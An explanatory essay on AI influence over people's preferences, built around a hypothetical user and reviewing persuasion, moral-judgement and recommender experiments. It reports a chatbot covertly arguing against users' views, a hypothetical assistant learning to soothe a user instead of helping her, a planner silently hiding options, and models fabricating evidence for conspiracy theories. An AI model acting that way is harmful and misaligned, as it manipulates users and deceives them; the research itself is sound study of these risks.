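# How Fast May an AI Shift People's Preferences Toward What They Would Endorse?

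## What does it mean to shift people toward what they would endorse?

AI systems now influence their users' preferences. Chatbots answer questions, argue and give advice, while recommender systems select and order what each user sees on a video or shopping site. Both can change what a person believes and wants. After thinking them over, the person would welcome some of these changes and resent others. If she would welcome a change, is that enough to make it legitimate, or does it also matter how the system brought it about and how fast?

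Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, has mostly set this question aside. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that most alignment methods assume people's preferences stay the same while the system learns them and acts on them. The paper finds this assumption reasonable for short interactions but false in general. Over longer periods, people adapt to what is available to them, drift, learn, reflect, and sometimes deliberately try to value something new. Someone who consults an assistant every day for years will be using it while these changes happen.

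### Preferences, beliefs and endorsement

Suppose a user named Maya rates her agreement with "I should eat less meat" at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. Her AI assistant estimates that after full reflection she would rate it at 70.

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose some things over others. The word covers tastes (Maya likes lamb better than lentils), goals (she wants to lower her cholesterol) and values (she puts convenience ahead of the welfare of chickens). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations and separates them from matters of fact. Beliefs are about matters of fact, such as how much greenhouse gas a cow produces or how farmers keep pigs.

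In practice beliefs and values change together, and Maya's number mixes them. Suppose she learns that beef does far more damage to the climate than she had thought. She may go from 30 to 45 because that belief changed, while caring about the climate exactly as much as before. If she instead comes to care about pigs, having been indifferent to them before, a value has changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat these as different problems for an AI system. When people change by learning or reasoning, a system could in principle aim at the preferences they would have if they knew more. That target gives no guidance when people change by drift, by choice or through a new way of life, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones. The assistant's estimate of 70 could rest on either kind of change, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

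Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would give to a preference after thinking it over with good information. It is hypothetical, since Maya has not done the thinking. It differs from retrospective endorsement, which is approval given after the person has already changed. Maya may be delighted once she is at 70, but a skilled enough manipulator could also make her delighted to be at 5. Whether anyone can know what she would endorse is a hard problem, but we assume for now that the estimate is correct.

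### Direction, means and rate

Maya could have one of three assistants. The first moves her from 30 to 70 in a single evening. The second moves her two points a week, so she reaches 70 after twenty weeks. The third does not change her view.

These descriptions specify the direction of the change, toward or away from what Maya would endorse, and its rate, meaning how far the system moves her per unit of time, but not the means. The evening could consist of four hours of accurate answers to questions that Maya herself keeps asking, or of one faked video from a slaughterhouse. The twenty weeks could consist of an open conversation every Sunday, or of using a meal planner that silently drops meat dishes from its suggestions. The faked video is clearly manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their capacity to weigh reasons. Philosophers dispute the exact definition,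 and they disagree about cases like the silent meal planner.

Since the three features vary independently, a change can pass on one and fail on another:

| What happens to Maya | Direction | Means | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers to her own questions take her from 30 to 70 | Toward her reflective view | Open | 40 points in an evening |
| A faked video takes her from 30 to 70 | Toward it | Deceptive | 40 points in an evening |
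| Sunday conversations take her from 30 to 70 | Toward it | Open | 2 points a week |
| Meat dishes silently disappear from her suggestions and she goes from 30 to 70 | Toward it | Hidden | 2 points a week |
| Sunday conversations about cost and protein take her from 30 to 10 | Away from it | Open | 2 points a week |

Most people will object to the faked video, even though the change it produces is in a good direction. The evening of accurate answers and the twenty Sunday conversations differ only in speed, so the dispute over speed depends on how we judge those two cases. Someone who thinks speed matters in itself has to find a fault in the evening that the Sundays lack. Those who disagree will say that fast change is suspicious only because it so often comes by bad means or leaves no time to discover that the direction was wrong.

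### Why leaving her alone is not neutral

The third assistant looks like the safe choice. Whether it is depends on what "alone" means, and that takes one more definition.

Influence is any difference a system makes to a person's beliefs or preferences, compared with a baseline. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that any claim of influence needs a baseline, and they use the course the person's evaluations would have taken without the system. Those evaluations might have changed anyway. Say Maya's sister has turned vegetarian, and without any assistant Maya's answer would rise from 30 by half a point a week, reaching 40 after twenty weeks. The assistant that takes her to 70 in that time has then contributed 30 of the 40 points she rises, at a rate of one and a half points a week. An assistant that keeps her at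 30 has also influenced her, by ten points downward, although her answer never moved.

People's answers about what they would endorse can vary even when no AI is trying to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

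Some participants seemed to change how they decided, for instance by relying on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Others looked erratic. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but they conclude that a record of choices doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Their either-or questions yield no error margin for a 0 to 100 scale. Still, if people waver this much over who gets a kidney, a two-point rise from one Sunday to the next is probably undetectable in any single week. It would show only in the trend, compared with an estimated baseline.

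"Leaving Maya alone" could then mean giving her no assistant, giving her one that plans her meals but never raises the subject of meat, or giving her one that works to hold her at 30. The second case is the realistic one, and it is not neutral. The planner has learned from her past orders that she picks chicken and beef, so it suggests them. She cooks them, gets better at cooking them, and orders more. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop in general terms. Preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour often comes first and gives rise to new preferences, and people tend to prefer what they find easy to do. A system that learns someone's preferences and acts on them therefore also strengthens them.

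Others reach the same conclusion. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) survey research on how tools, media and even survey questions shape what people want. They conclude that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral", because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) hold that every way of choosing recommendations will influence users' preferences to some extent. That influence need not be large or objectionable, but a designer who wants to avoid influencing Maya has to say which course counts as uninfluenced, and all the candidates have defects.

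The simplest candidate is Maya's starting point, 30. The 2022 recommender paper tries a measure of this kind but calls it very crude, since a system that optimised for it alone would try to keep people as they are. Its better candidate is how preferences would evolve under random recommendations, which it calls "natural preference shifts". Random recommendations remove the influence of the system's own choices, but not any slant in the available options. If nine recipes in ten contain meat, Maya will still mostly see recipes with meat.

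Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. The right comparison may be minimal intervention in some contexts and a human tutor for a teaching system. They add that a no-intervention baseline works badly when a person is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. Choosing a baseline is thus partly a judgement about what people are owed, so two observers can agree on everything Maya's assistant did and still disagree about how much it influenced her.

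### Preferences about being changed

In their 2022 paper, Franklin and colleagues called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems alter what people want. They define preference very broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking, including emotions and habits as well as considered judgements. They use this broad definition to answer a common defence from designers who steer behaviour, which is that they only influence what people do and leave their options open. That defence leaves out part of the effect if behaviour feeds back into preference.

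The paper distinguishes preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. It never formally defines the boundaries between them, and it leaves to its proposed field the question of when a change is ethically appropriate. It does identify two kinds of preference that such a boundary would have to take into account.

Meta-preferences are preferences about what one's preferences are or will be. Maya may enjoy bacon and wish she did not. Preference-change preferences concern the process by which preferences form. Maya might be glad to care more about animals and still object if a faked video caused the change. Franklin and colleagues cite a draft of the European Union's AI Act that prohibited systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a harmful way. They also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to unconscious influence because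 it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand. He rejects induced addiction but accepts learning and deliberate work on one's own character. Franklin and colleagues conclude from such cases that people have strong reason to want any process that changes them to be free of manipulation, to be carried out with their interests in mind and to help them toward their own goals.

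Maya's meta-preferences concern the direction in which her preferences change, and her preference-change preferences concern the means. The paper's examples barely cover the rate of change, but the idea could include it. For example, Maya could want to change her mind about food slowly or quickly.

These higher-order preferences do not settle the question by themselves. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a faint wish to be the sort of person who likes lentils should not automatically override a deep love of lamb. They also note that the usual conditions for ideal reflection, such as full information, no pressure and plenty of time, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life. For someone like that, using "70 after full reflection"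 as the standard already favors her reflective preferences over her emotional ones. Preferences about change can also change. If an assistant made Maya comfortable with rapid persuasion, it would have changed the standard by which she might have objected to it.

### Two ways to go wrong

If some changes are legitimate, meaning that the person has no good complaint against the process that produced them, then an AI system can go wrong either by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, says that AI systems should avoid both. The faked video causes an illegitimate change. A meal planner prevents a legitimate one if it keeps Maya at 30 when she would otherwise have thought it over and moved higher.

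The second error is easier to overlook because the system may be doing exactly what its user asked. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate, software that acts on a person's behalf, which serves her stated objective while gradually making her less able to revise it. If Maya tells her planner at 30 to stop showing her vegetarian food and it obeys perfectly, she loses one of the ordinary ways she might have come to think differently.

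An example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows how avoiding one of the two errors can risk the other. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Refusing may block a change of mind that she is entitled to, but complying may help undo a commitment she made because she expected to make this kind of request.

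Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that in training it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help. They also compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's successive preferences a system should serve, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

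The same trade-off applies to Maya. If 70 is right, then for every week a cautious assistant holds back, she eats in a way she would reject on reflection. But if 70 is wrong, an assistant that moves her to 70 in an evening does so before she has had a chance to find out that it's wrong.

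## How much can a conversation with an AI change a person's mind?

In the largest recent experiments, one persuasive conversation with a chatbot moves the average participant by roughly 10 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. A minority move 40 points or more, as Maya does in the evening version of her story. Most of these participants were taking paid surveys and had agreed to discuss a single topic. The effect was far smaller in the one long experiment on everyday use. On policy questions, most of the shift is gone within a year.

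### Fourteen minutes of text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the size of the effect, drawing on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100. Software paired each participant at random with an AI or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. The pair exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The persuasive effect is how much further ratings moved in the persuaded group than in the control group.

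The AI was more persuasive than all the debaters and professional canvassers it was compared with. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics by vote, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, added in a later experiment, came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

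| Persuader | Average shift beyond the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human message length and writing speed | about 10 points |
| AI without those limits | about 13 points |

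The gap between the AI and the elite debaters was 4.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of humans. So switching sides after a single conversation, as Maya does, is common, although most people who switch do not move as far along the scale as she does.

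The effect extended to donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Thirteen points in 14 minutes is nearly a point a minute. Maya's 40 points over a four-hour evening would be a much slower pace. But nothing in these results suggests that a conversation seventeen times as long has seventeen times the effect, and there is evidence that most of the movement comes early.

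### Speed or information?

The AI had an obvious advantage in writing speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the AI and the debaters.

The researchers first coached 43 of the debaters, who came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards the debaters made about 50% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but they were not significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

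The researchers then limited the AI's messages to about the length of a debater's and delayed each reply by an average of 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval, −1.7 to 1.6). It still persuaded people about as well as the best humans in the study did.

The experiment can't show whether speed itself persuades, because the cap changed length and delay together. Since the number of turns stayed the same, the cap also cut the total amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. To isolate speed, someone would have to test an AI that delivers all 37 claims slowly.

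Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the quantity of information it gave. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer statistically detectable. When they capped the AI, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell most, while ratings of how understood they felt fell about half as much.

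Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. This is uncomfortable for the version of Maya's evening in which the answers are accurate, because inaccurate answers would feel much the same to her.

These are mostly correlations between groups. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, got at the cause more directly by removing one ingredient at a time. Their 2,193 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it, on average just over 80 out of 100. An AI then argued against it. In the standard version of the first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points. The variations changed what the AI wrote or how the researchers presented it:

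- When they told the AI to be as brief as possible, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and belief fell by 13.8 points.
- When they told it to inform people and not to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points.
- When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The AI still called the theory false, but it relied far more on stories and metaphors.

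Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full dialogue and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. Most of the effect therefore comes from the first good answer, which is one reason to doubt that a four-hour conversation would have the effect of seventeen short ones.

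Shortening the AI's messages made it less persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, while *Just the Facts* halved the text and found no loss. The size of the cuts may explain the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI went from 37 claims to 12, while the brief AI in *Just the Facts* still made about 18 per conversation, down from 26. If the effect follows the logarithm of the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' data suggest, then their 4.2-point loss implies that a cut from 26 to 18 should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points. The estimate in *Just the Facts* ranges from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger, so a loss of that size is barely within the range. This calculation is rough, because one experiment concerned policy and the other conspiracy theories, and the two teams counted claims differently. *Just the Facts* could also reliably detect only differences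 of at least 6 to 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. Removing facts clearly makes the AI less persuasive, but removing words while keeping most of the facts matters less and may not matter at all.

We still lack a clean test of pace. We can't tell from these experiments whether Maya would change her mind more if she read the same twenty facts in one evening or over twenty Sundays.

### From paid surveys to everyday use

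All of these participants knew they were in a study and spent the conversation on the topic the researchers had set. In March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le) reported a similar result from two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Seven leading models, taken together, persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

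Eight months later, one of those three researchers published contrary evidence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

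Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the standard deviation on a 100-point scale were 25 points, the open conversation would move people by 9 points, close to the shifts in the other experiments, and the eight weeks of covert argument would move them by less than 1 point.

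Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for politics. Survey experiments measure how a conversation affects someone who has it, but everyday influence also depends on how many such conversations people have. The two arms of the field experiment differ in this respect as well as in secrecy. The open conversation was about the policy from start to finish, while the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening to bring it up. Many people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which probably explains some of the tenfold gap.

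Food is different. Someone who plans her meals with an assistant raises the subject every day, and if she asks it whether she should eat less meat, she has started the open conversation herself. The survey figures are a better guide to Maya's evening than to the average voter's autumn. On the other hand, the field experiment makes one familiar fear look less likely, at least for argument: the assistant that slips in a remark here and there until its user has changed her mind without noticing. At the pace Kalla measured, and with the same assumed spread of 25 points, covert argument would move Maya by about a tenth of a point a week. Twenty weeks of it would take her from 30 to 32. (A planner that hides the meat dishes isn't arguing with her, so this doesn't tell us how well that would work.)

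Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, we should be able to see it working. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, claims only that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than AI's persuasive ability suggests. Simon's claim is easier to defend, because not seeing an effect in an election is weak evidence about what happens when one person consults one assistant for years. In discussing their own results, Hackenburg and colleagues expect exposure to matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion, and they note that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get from anyone who isn't being paid for it.

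### How long the change lasts

Early studies of AI persuasion followed participants only briefly. The first experiments on conspiracy beliefs, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, found large reductions in belief (0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations) and followed participants for two months. A 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and a partly overlapping team followed participants for one month. Both teams found effects that outlasted the conversation, as did an experiment with voters before recent national elections. According to Smithsonian Magazine, about six minutes with a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Kamala Harris and Harris supporters more than two points toward Trump, with larger shifts in Canada and Poland. Scientific American reported that many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

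In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in their policy experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again, most about ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The extra giving to charity had also disappeared after four and a half months.

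About 15 percent of the AI's effect therefore survived. If Maya's 40-point shift faded in the same proportion, she would be at about 36 the following summer, not far from where she started. She would have had time to reconsider, even though the assistant gave her none that evening.

This is only partly reassuring. An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a little of the change, or that most people returned to their old view while a few kept all of it. The participants also had only one conversation on each topic in each experiment, whereas Maya can keep going back to the same assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, and it may be the most important one for an assistant in daily use. The effects of twenty Sunday conversations might accumulate, or each conversation might do little more than replace what faded during the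 week.

The follow-up also bears on whether fast persuasion lasts. Psychologists have found that attitudes people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left participants less chance to think of objections than the slower human ones did. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster, but they did not. By the researchers' calculation, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans'. Since the remaining human effect may be zero, the comparison is too uncertain to show that fast persuasion lasts as well as slow persuasion. But the experiment also doesn't support the belief that quick changes of mind are shallow.

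### Values and moral judgements

A value is broader than an opinion on a policy, so a conversation that changes how much weight someone gives to success or family may affect many of their decisions.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found that a conversation with an AI can change a person's mind even when nobody is trying to persuade them. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current one. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their values. Before writing about the second dilemma, three quarters of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything or advocate any value. The others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

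The people who had talked with an AI then gave more weight to personal aims, especially success and status, relative to social ones such as caring for others and keeping to tradition. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three AI systems moved people in much the same direction. The difference had nearly disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The whole session typically lasted 29 minutes.

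Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting ranking of values from the values active in her mind during one decision, and their result concerns only the second. A brief shift still matters if she makes a decision while it lasts. Maya can reconsider her opinion of meat next week, but someone who resigns from a job ten minutes after discussing it with a chatbot may not be able to undo that. Participants' opinions of the AI, including how much they liked or trusted it, did not predict whose values shifted.

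A smaller experiment reports lasting changes in moral judgement. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 participants, most of them young adults, to rate how immoral eight acts were from 1 to 9. One example was a manager who promotes a relative despite the relative's poor work. Participants discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement. After rating the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

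When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of the people who returned, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed barely changed. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over time, but the change between the rating right after the conversation and the one two weeks later was not statistically significant in either direction.

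A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. Its instructions were to argue for leniency whenever someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness whenever it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway when people answer a second time, because part of what made them extreme was chance (regression to the mean). Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiment showed that people often give different answers to the same moral question, so there is plenty of chance involved.

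The control condition is weaker evidence against regression to the mean than it seems. Its average began near the middle, at about 5.5, because it mixed high and low first ratings. If the high ratings drifted down and the low ones drifted up, the average would stay the same, and it did stay the same. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out regression to the mean. Even so, the study had only 53 people, and the chatbot always argued in the direction that regression to the mean would move the ratings, so the size of the effect deserves little weight. A larger study could fix this by choosing the direction of the argument at random, whatever the first rating was. Until someone runs one, the claim that five minutes with a chatbot changes moral judgements for weeks is plausible but not well established.

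### The same ability in the other direction

The findings so far don't show that an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. It might be, since an AI arguing against a false conspiracy theory has better evidence to work with than one arguing for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it.

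After the researchers removed the safeguards from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, it lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for it. These effects did not differ significantly in size. The version with safeguards had almost the same effects, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. Participants thought better of the AI when it was misleading them, rating its arguments as stronger and feeling they had learned more new information.

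The averages don't show that 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. These are the best figures we have for how unusual Maya's shift would be. At least among people who start out undecided, a shift as large as hers in one conversation is uncommon but well within the observed range, in both directions. We should assume that an assistant able to move her from 30 to 70 could also move someone else from 70 to 30.

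In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues also told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories worked as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points. Arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly a third of the earlier effect. This was partly because in about 15 percent of conversations the AI did not argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it once it began to lay out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, the effect was about a third weaker than without the instruction to be truthful.

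A rule of accuracy did not remove the remaining 4.6 points. The AI could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have made them harmless, without stating much that was false. An assistant could give Maya a false picture of farming while quoting only true statistics.

The researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So a capable model can be built to resist this kind of instruction, though in early 2026 most were not.

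Finally, the researchers tried to correct the beliefs of participants whom the AI had argued into a theory. They told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Conditions were about as favourable as they could be, since the correction came within the same session and from people who knew exactly which claims were false. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 percent after the AI presented invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after the correction.

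## Do recommender systems change what people want?

Experiments clearly show that recommender systems change what people watch and whom they follow. In one large experiment, they also shifted some political opinions, by about a third as much as a single open conversation did in Kalla's field experiment with chatbots. Whether they change people's tastes and values is harder to say, because a click is poor evidence of what someone wants.

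### The feedback loop

Suppose Maya uses an app that shows her short cooking videos. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how one of China's largest short-video platforms chooses what to show, in a cycle of four steps:

1. **Predict.** The software narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. It scores each one by how long this user will probably watch it and how likely she is to like or share it, with weights that reflect the company's business goals.
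2. **Show.** It sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to her phone.
3. **Observe.** It records what she watches, skips, likes and shares. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.
4. **Retrain.** The records update the system's numerical profile of her, and the next predictions start from the new profile.

The cycle can cause a mistake to persist. If the app wrongly predicts that Maya dislikes lentils, it will rarely show her a lentil recipe, so she will rarely do anything that could correct the prediction.

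Now suppose that over three months lentil dishes go from one in ten of the videos she watches to four in ten. The app may simply be showing her more of them. She may have got into the habit of tapping on a familiar cook who happens to use lentils. Or she may have come to like lentils. These explanations predict different things:

| What changed | The app returns to its old mix of videos | Maya orders from a restaurant menu |
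|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Her viewing returns to normal at once | She orders what she used to |
| Habit | Her viewing returns to normal slowly | She mostly orders what she used to |
| Preference | She keeps picking out the lentil videos | She orders lentils more often |

To tell them apart, a researcher needs a log of what the app showed Maya and what she watched, some random variation in what it showed, and a measure of her choices outside the app, before and after. A company's own records can supply the log and the variation, but measuring her choices outside the app takes a survey or an experiment.

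In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) use data on two million Netflix users to study why someone who is recommended a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. They attribute 51 percent of the difference to existing taste, 42 percent to targeting, meaning that Netflix recommends titles to people who respond unusually strongly to the recommendation, and 7 percent to the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone. So most of what looks like influence in viewing figures may be good matching. But their model infers taste from what people have already watched, which earlier recommendations helped to determine, so the 51 percent doesn't measure the taste that people would have had without Netflix.

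### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on attitudes. In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some, and added others from accounts they did not follow. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study.

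About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure what happens when people turn the algorithm on and what happens when they turn it off, each time compared with similar users who kept their old setting. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
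|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except the last, while turning it off had no significant effects. Affective polarization means hostility toward the other party, not disagreement with its policies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the combined attitudes is 0.04 to 0.21. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans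 consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back, which Gauthier and colleagues attribute to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20 percent more conservative posts, 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations. Some users then began to follow the accounts they saw. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not switch. As a result, the chronological feeds of those who switched contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts,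 which they would have kept seeing if they had switched back. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably started following such accounts long before the experiment, and turning it off did not change whom they followed.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because no participant turned the algorithm on and then off again. The two halves of the experiment involved different people, and those who had sought out the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute. A small sample doesn't explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect, since that half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other.

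Of these measures, the users' ranking of policy priorities is the closest to a preference, and the researchers measured it in a survey, away from the feed. But a changed ranking could reflect a change in values or a change in beliefs, such as a new belief that crime is rising, and the survey can't separate the two.

The change was also slow. If the standard deviation on a 100-point scale is 25 points, as we assumed for the chatbot experiments, 0.12 standard deviations is 3 points in seven weeks, or less than half a point a week. At that rate Maya would need nearly two years to get from 30 to 70, and we can't know from a seven-week experiment whether the effect would keep accumulating for that long.

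### Why other experiments came out differently

Before this experiment, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no effect on political attitudes. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

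The Meta experiment only turned the algorithm off, and its result agrees with that half of the X experiment. It provides little evidence about how the algorithm affected people when they first used it. The accounts they followed may explain why nothing changed, but another Meta experiment from the same election makes that less certain. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that showing people less content from those who agreed with them did not change their attitudes either. If the accounts people follow were maintaining their opinions, seeing less from the like-minded ones should have had some effect. Opinions, once formed, may persist without much reinforcement.

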